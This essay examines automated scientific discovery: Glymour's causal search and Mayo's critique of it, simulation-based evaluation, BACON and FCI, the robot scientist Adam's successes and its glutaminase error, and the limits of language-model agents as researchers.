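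−2 ln L + c k ln n,

where L measures how well the model fits the data, k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model, n is the number of cases and c is a penalty that the researcher chooses. Lower is better. Glymour's table used c = 4 and n = 1,000, so each new link must improve the fit by at least 4 × ln 1,000, or 27.6 points. For two variables with no other links, this requires a correlation of about 0.165. Unrelated variables reach that by chance about once in seven million pairs.

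Ioannidis's formula predicts the last row rather well, although Glymour writes that, according to Ioannidis's conclusion, these results "should be impossible". A million variables form about 500 billion pairs, so R is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying R by the statistical power of 0.95 gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 13 times the false-alarm rate of one in seven million. Roughly 93 percent of the reported links should therefore be true, compared with the 93.9 percent that Glymour reports. At the 0.05 significance level, the same formula gives about four true links in every 100,000 reported.

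The strict threshold protects the search from false alarms, and people who test one hypothesis at a time could use one too, as particle physicists already do. Glymour predicts that psychologists who adopted the physicists' standard "would rarely if ever in a career have a hypothesis to publish". Search works better under a strict threshold because it examines every pair and so still finds most of the true links, whereas a scientist with a single guess usually finds nothing.

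### Glymour and Mayo

In *Glymour at the PSA*, Mayo replied that Glymour had compared good searching with bad testing. Glymour's "confirmatory" researcher infers a genuine effect from one significant result, and then infers a cause from that effect. Mayo calls both steps fallacies and points out that the statistician R. A. Fisher had denounced them decades earlier. Fisher regarded a phenomenon as demonstrated only when researchers knew how to design an experiment that would rarely fail to give a significant result.

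Glymour's numbers support this criticism. If his false positives had mostly been chance results, lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.01 should have removed most of them, but the rate hardly changed. Many were probably real correlations between variables that share a cause. Randomised experiments are designed to exclude such correlations, and the simulation didn't include one.

Mayo also thought that Ioannidis's proper target was "cherry picking", where researchers try many analyses and report the one that worked. Glymour had the stronger case here, because Ioannidis had explicitly included microarrays and other "high-throughput" research. An anonymous commenter on Mayo's post defended search with the good point that one can know exactly how much freedom a search procedure has, whereas nobody knows how many hypotheses an investigator considered before choosing one to test.

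The exchange reflects an older dispute about whether data can support a hypothesis that came from the same data. Many people think they cannot, and Mayo (2008) calls their rule the "no double-counting" requirement. Causal search breaks this rule by design, since it uses the same data to build a graph and to support it.

In 2012 Glymour answered by treating search as estimation. To learn the average height of a population, researchers calculate the average of a sample, which counts as evidence about the population. They aren't expected to guess the average before measuring anyone and then test the guess. A causal search likewise estimates a table with a row and a column for each variable, in which a 1 means the row variable causes the column variable and a 0 means it doesn't.

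This refutes the rule as a general principle, but it doesn't show that any particular search is reliable. Mayo commented that how someone selects a hypothesis for testing affects how good the test is. Glymour's argument is consistent with this, because the quality of an estimate depends on the procedure that produced it. The average height of the ten tallest people in a sample is also calculated from data, but it is a bad estimate of the population's average height.

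Glymour then pointed out that testing without a search can also produce poor evidence. Social scientists often treat a causal model as supported if a test fails to reject it, for example a model of how watching violent television in childhood affects people later. But many models they never considered might pass the same test. Mayo agreed that such a result is poor evidence, but warned that searching through subgroups until one shows an association leads to the opposite mistake.

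By 2022 Mayo and Glymour were both using the vocabulary of severe testing. For Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test if the analysis would very probably have found flaws in it, had there been any. Glymour argued that causal search algorithms test their models severely while constructing them, since a link has to survive many attempts to remove it. Mayo held that searching can ruin a test or strengthen it, and gave DNA matching as a case where it helps. Each person whose DNA doesn't match is ruled out as a suspect, whereas trying 100 analyses and reporting the best one rules out nothing. Causal search resembles DNA matching to the extent that its tests eliminate rival explanations, which depends on assumptions such as faithfulness.

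### Judging a search by simulation

A standard error indicates how far off an average is likely to be. Most causal searches have nothing comparable, because the sample size they need depends on the unknown truth. Ramsey and colleagues know of only one causal search algorithm with a proof strong enough to give error rates for finite samples, and it can handle only a handful of variables. Glymour's 2016 manuscript had also credited PC-Max with such a proof for sparse graphs. Ramsey and colleagues add that a graph with thousands of links is almost certain to contain an error, so the probability that the whole graph is correct isn't a useful measure.

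They propose judging a procedure by its precision and recall on simulated data. A researcher makes up causal structures of the kind expected in a field, generates data that resemble real measurements, runs the search, and compares the result with the structure that produced the data.

Their main example is functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Ruben Sanchez-Romero and colleagues built 18 models of connections between brain regions, including the feedback loops that are hardest to recover. They generated 60 samples from each model, with 500 measurements per sample, the size of a typical study. Two search methods had average precision above 90 percent, with average recall of 60 percent for the first and 80 percent for the second. If a network has 100 real connections, the second method would find about 80 and report fewer than nine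 false ones. Both methods rely on brain measurements not following a bell curve. The team also tested the methods on simulated data based on the known wiring of macaque brains, with more than 90 variables.

Astronomers use the same strategy for classification. A program called EXPLORE looks for planets around other stars by detecting the regular dimming of a star as a planet passes in front of it. Its developers add artificial stars, some with artificial planets, to real images and count how many the program finds. Astronomers detect dark matter by the way its gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies. Siamak Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a neural network to learn what real galaxies look like, then generated artificial ones with a known distortion.

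Brain researchers have to invent their test cases with limited evidence about what real networks are like, whereas the dark-matter team could extract the important features from existing images. In both cases, nature may differ from the simulation. Ramsey and colleagues admit that tests of methods for discovering gene regulation went badly wrong because the simulations left out features of the measurement process, the microarray problem that Glymour's group had identified. They reply that ordinary experiments have the same weakness, since the people in an experiment may differ from everyone else. This is a fair point, although experiments at least use data from real people.

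In 2012 Glymour wrote that simulations should "explore the bounds of failure, not just easy cases". The million-variable test was an easy case in several ways. All relationships were linear, there were no hidden common causes, and every direct effect had a strength of at least 0.5. There were also so few links among so many variables that hardly any variable could have affected another both directly and through a third. The test therefore almost never produced the kind of cancellation between direct and indirect effects that can make a search reverse an arrow.

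## Which scientific judgments machines can take over

In Glymour's simulations, the program received a table of variables and had to work out which of them cause which. In real research, somebody has to choose the variables and the question, then decide which experiments to run and how far to trust the results. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the practice of science*, argue that these judgments are hard to automate for different reasons. Choosing a question draws on scattered and partly subjective information, such as colleagues' opinions and funding announcements. Choosing an experiment can mean searching more designs than a computer can work through. Choosing between models can depend on personal preference, which is hard to turn into an instruction for a machine.

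### Choosing the question

People chose the problems that TETRAD and Nomad worked on. Needleman asked whether lead harms children years before anyone ran TETRAD on the data, and people sent Nomad to Antarctica to look for meteorites. Robot scientists, which form hypotheses and test them in a laboratory without human help, don't choose their own problems either. King and colleagues concede that their two robot scientists, Adam and Eve, are "very far from being autonomous agents seeking out their own scientific problems".

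Part of the difficulty is that nobody can say precisely what makes a question worth asking. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe a project in which more than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated AI-generated research ideas. The project now has over 4,000 rated ideas, but Krenn and Champion still can't explain what makes an idea interesting, so programmers have no agreed quantity to maximise.

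One substitute, used in game-playing programs, is to reward a program for taking actions whose consequences it predicts badly. With this "curiosity," programs can play many games without using the score. The rule would work less well in a laboratory, where a robot might spend its time on a faulty sensor because it can't predict the readings.

Krenn and Champion's essay appeared in an issue of *Dædalus* on AI and science, 22 years after the journal published Glymour's. The issue's editor, the Google executive James Manyika, gives AlphaFold as a leading example. This program predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Manyika (2026) reports in *Introductory Notes* that its developers have released predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, and that more than 3.3 million scientists have used them. But the prediction problem was already about fifty years old, so AlphaFold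 shows how much a machine can do once people have chosen a problem and decided what counts as a solution.

Musslick and colleagues add that people should stay involved in choosing questions, because what is worth knowing depends on society's changing needs. That argument would hold even if machines became good at choosing questions.

### Choosing the variables

Users can give a program some of the special knowledge behind the first objection in the 1987 chapter by Spirtes and colleagues. Kawalec describes a case in which TETRAD was applied to a classic study of American careers by the sociologists Peter Blau and Otis Dudley Duncan, who had data on more than 20,000 people. The five variables were a person's education, first job and later occupation, and the father's education and occupation. The user told the program which variables came earlier in time. For five variables, a complete time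 order reduces the number of possible graphs from 4¹⁰, about a million, to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

TETRAD found the same causal links as Blau and Duncan, plus one more, from the father's education to the first job. That left only one of the ten pairs of variables without a direct link. Kawalec takes this as a sign that the sample mixed groups of people whose careers had different causes. If so, the data lacked a variable that would separate the groups, and someone who knew about American society would have to suggest one.

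Some researchers now make nearly the opposite objection. Manyika reports that the computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks building human knowledge into AI helps at first but later blocks progress, because it biases a system towards what people already believe. Whether it blocks progress depends on the knowledge. Telling a program that a father's schooling comes before his child's first job does no harm, because it is true, but Gregory's geology would have kept a computer from finding diamonds in South Africa.

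A program can also build new variables out of old ones. Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Scientific Discovery*, describe how BACON, a program that Pat Langley introduced in 1977, rediscovered Kepler's third law from each planet's distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to go round, P. When two quantities rise together, BACON tries dividing one by the other. When one rises as the other falls, it tries multiplying them. Three planets are enough to show the steps, with distances in multiples of the Earth's and periods in years:

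| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program forms D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P, which rises as D/P falls. It then multiplies D/P by D²/P to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The program derived D³/P² itself, but a person had chosen distance and period for the table from everything astronomers knew about planets.

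### Forming hypotheses

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that science by computer was impossible. According to Ramsey and colleagues, he argued that scientific theories contain "theoretical quantities" that nobody measures directly, and that no computer could find such quantities and work out their roles. BACON's D³/P² is not a counterexample, since it can be calculated from measurements. Glymour and his co-authors respond with the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm from the lead study, which can detect that an unmeasured cause exists.

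For example, let A be pupils' marks in mathematics and B their marks in French, and let X and Y be the hours of tutoring they had in each subject. Suppose that

A = X + L and B = Y + L,

where L is something nobody measured, and X, Y and L are independent with variance 1. The marks in the two subjects then have a correlation of 0.5. Mathematics tutoring is correlated with marks in mathematics but not in French, and French tutoring with marks in French but not in mathematics.

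If ability in one subject improved the other, tutoring pupils in mathematics would raise their French marks, or tutoring them in French would raise their mathematics marks. Neither happens, so, given the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, the two marks must have a hidden common cause. In FCI's output, a double-headed arrow between the marks represents this.

This refutes Hempel if he meant that no program could detect an unmeasured quantity. But detecting L is much less than inventing a concept. L could be diligence, intelligence or a quiet home to study in. It could even be the sum of two unrelated quantities, each with variance 1/2, because the correlations would be the same. Someone who has the concept of diligence can recognise it in people who never took either exam, and can think of ways to measure it. FCI's arrow only means that something affects both marks. Similarly, the correlations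 among Spearman's four test scores suggested a single hidden cause, but Spearman himself interpreted it as general intelligence.

Other programs have gone further. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, describes GELL-MANN, a 1991 program named after one of the physicists who proposed quarks. It took known particles and their properties and worked out what hidden components they might have. Electric charge shows the idea. Suppose a proton, with charge 1, consists of two components of one type and one of another, and a neutron, with charge 0, consists of one of the first type and two of the second. If the charges of the two types are u and d, then

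2u + d = 1 and u + 2d = 0,

which gives u = 2/3 and d = −1/3. These are the charges of the "up" and "down" quarks. Unlike L, the new entities have definite properties, and physicists can look for them in other particles. That comes close to inventing a concept, although the programmers had supplied the idea that particles have parts whose properties add up. Hempel therefore underestimated what a program can do within a framework that people provide, but neither FCI nor GELL-MANN shows that a program can invent the framework.

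### Designing and running experiments

Adam formed much simpler hypotheses, all of them that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme. King's group built it to study "orphan" enzymes, which yeast appears to make but whose genes are unknown. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, write that robot scientists need problems defined this concretely. They credit part of Adam's success to what its designers left out of its model of yeast, because a fuller model might have produced hypotheses the robot could not test.

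*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam's research cycle. For each orphan enzyme, Adam looks up the genes that encode it in other organisms and searches yeast for genes with similar sequences. Each match gives a hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes the enzyme. From its model of yeast's chemistry, Adam works out which nutrients should affect the growth of yeast that lacks the gene. It grows that yeast and normal yeast, each with and without the nutrients, and measures growth by how cloudy the cultures become. Finally, it compares the growth curves statistically and uses the result to update the model. Adam could set up up to 1,000 experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days.

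Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 for which there had been no earlier evidence. The researchers checked three of its conclusions by hand, using more direct chemical tests, and confirmed all three. They also found that other biologists had already published strong evidence for six of the 20. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete.

Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so there are roughly 78,000 ways to pair one of them with one of the 13 enzymes. The robot Adam narrowed these down to 20 by searching, as Glymour recommends. But it then deduced what each hypothesis implied and tested the prediction by experiment. King and colleagues call this a "hypothetico-deductive methodology", and it is essentially the method that Glymour attacks as "Popperian". They begin their paper with Glymour's revolution and end it with his remark that the automation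 of discovery meets fierce resistance, yet their robots automate the tradition he wanted to replace. One can therefore accept that machines are taking over discovery without accepting Glymour's case against testing hypotheses one at a time. King and colleagues infer, however, that Popper would have denied that a machine could do science, because he thought that forming hypotheses takes human creativity.

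King and colleagues also consider Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection that a computing machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. On this view, Adam's discoveries were already implicit in how its designers set up the problem. They reply that Adam learned from observing the physical world, so its conclusions weren't purely deductive. This is a good reply because nobody could have known without growing the yeast which of the 20 hypotheses would survive. But it doesn't show that Adam could have found a different problem to work on.

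Machines can also design experiments that people wouldn't think of. Krenn's programs have found new arrangements of equipment for quantum physics, including a way to entangle photons. The researchers usually need weeks to understand why such a design works. But most automated systems choose among experiments that people have listed, often using a model to predict which will be most informative. If the model is wrong, the system can choose a poor experiment. Musslick and colleagues cite simulations in which choosing experiments at random worked better than choosing them by theory.

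### Deciding what to believe

Adam reached one conclusion that its makers count as wrong. It predicted that the gene YIL033C encodes an enzyme called glutaminase, and experiments with 11 nutrients agreed. But the gene also encodes part of a protein that helps regulate the cell's metabolism, which could explain the same results. Adam couldn't consider this explanation because its model left out that kind of regulation. (The gene may do both jobs.)

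Nothing in the statistics indicated a problem. Adam estimated the probability of getting such a result by chance at less than 1 in 10,000, which made it one of the strongest of the 20. For two of the three genes that the researchers confirmed by hand, the probabilities were much higher, at 0.8 and 3.3 percent. These numbers indicate how strong the evidence is that removing the gene changed the yeast's growth, but not whether the model explains the change correctly.

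Another objection in the 1987 chapter was that discovery programs often break the rules of Bayesian reasoning, which require a scientist to give each hypothesis a probability and update it as evidence comes in. Spirtes and colleagues replied that TETRAD helps with a problem Bayesians already have. Suppose a researcher gives each of two models a probability of 45 percent and leaves 10 percent for the "catch-all", the possibility that both are wrong. If the data fit both models badly, the catch-all should become more probable, but nobody can calculate by how much, because it doesn't predict any particular data. TETRAD searches the catch-all for simple models that would make the data reasonably likely, though the researcher still has to decide how probable those models are. Adam had no way to search its own catch-all, which may have contained the truth about YIL033C.

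The chapter's remaining objection was that offering people such programs is "like playing with fire". Adam's mistake lends this worry some support, because a user who saw only the statistics would have been most confident in a conclusion that was probably wrong.

Kawalec cites Glymour's essay as evidence of a revolution that any theory of science has to account for, but the mathematics in Kawalec's own theory comes mainly from the philosopher Kevin Kelly. As a general standard, Kawalec suggests trusting a method if it is reliable, meaning that in every situation background knowledge allows, it eventually settles on the true hypothesis and never abandons it. For example, suppose investigators want to know whether everyone who drinks contaminated water catches cholera. A method that answers "yes" until they find a healthy person who drank the water, and "no" from then on, is reliable and changes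 its answer at most once. But as long as the answer is "yes", nobody can tell whether it is true or the investigators just haven't found an exception yet.

Scientists have to act before that question is settled, and doing so is harder in causal search because most procedures give no error rates for finite samples.

People also have to specify for a program what makes one theory better than another. Gower and colleagues list six qualities that philosophers have discussed, including accuracy, simplicity and scope, and cite a study which found that scientists disagree about their relative importance. In FGES, the person who sets the penalty c decides much of what the program will accept. If Glymour had set c to 1, a standard choice in statistics, instead of 4, about one in 116 unrelated pairs of variables would have passed as related by chance. In the million-variable test, that comes to more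 than four billion false alarms.

### Language-model agents

Glymour could describe exactly what his search procedures do. Each has a defined hypothesis space and a list of assumptions, and many have a proof of consistency. The AI agents of 2026 are language models, trained on enormous amounts of text, that can also run programs and search databases over many steps. They can propose any hypothesis they can put into words, and there is no theorem about when their answers will converge to the truth.

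Language models weaken the objection about special knowledge, because they have absorbed much of what people have written. An agent could suggest diligence as the hidden cause of the exam marks. It could also run FCI, though FCI's guarantees wouldn't cover the agent's choice of variables or its interpretation of the result. Gower and colleagues see a risk in using language models to evaluate theories, because researchers know little about how the models were trained and cannot properly question them. It is also impossible to say how many hypotheses an agent implicitly considered, so agents lack an advantage that search procedures had over human investigators.

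Suppose a team announces that its agents have found a new enzyme, and a critic suspects that people told them where to look. If a result came from the PC algorithm instead, a critic could rerun the program on the same data and see exactly what it contributed. Repeating the agents' search wouldn't show what they contributed, because the team's instructions or the model's training text may already have pointed to the answer.

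Manyika reports that Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects larger versions of current models to master the causal mechanisms of biology from enough observational data alone. But more observations don't always help, since a chain of causes and its reverse can produce the same correlations in a sample of any size. Experiments can distinguish the two, but a person or machine has to choose and run them.

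Kramer and colleagues rank automated science by levels, like those for self-driving cars. At the highest level, a system produces scientific knowledge with no human intervention. An agent that only carries out tasks chosen by people does not reach that level, however well it does them.

In mathematics, it matters much less how an agent arrived at its answer. A proof checker such as Lean takes a proof written in a formal language and verifies that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A proof that passes is valid even if the agent guessed it or tried a million other approaches first. People still need to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do this without following the proof.

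No such checker exists for the claim that a gene encodes an enzyme. A computer can verify that Adam's predictions follow from its model, as they did for YIL033C. Only more work on yeast can show whether the model leaves out something important.
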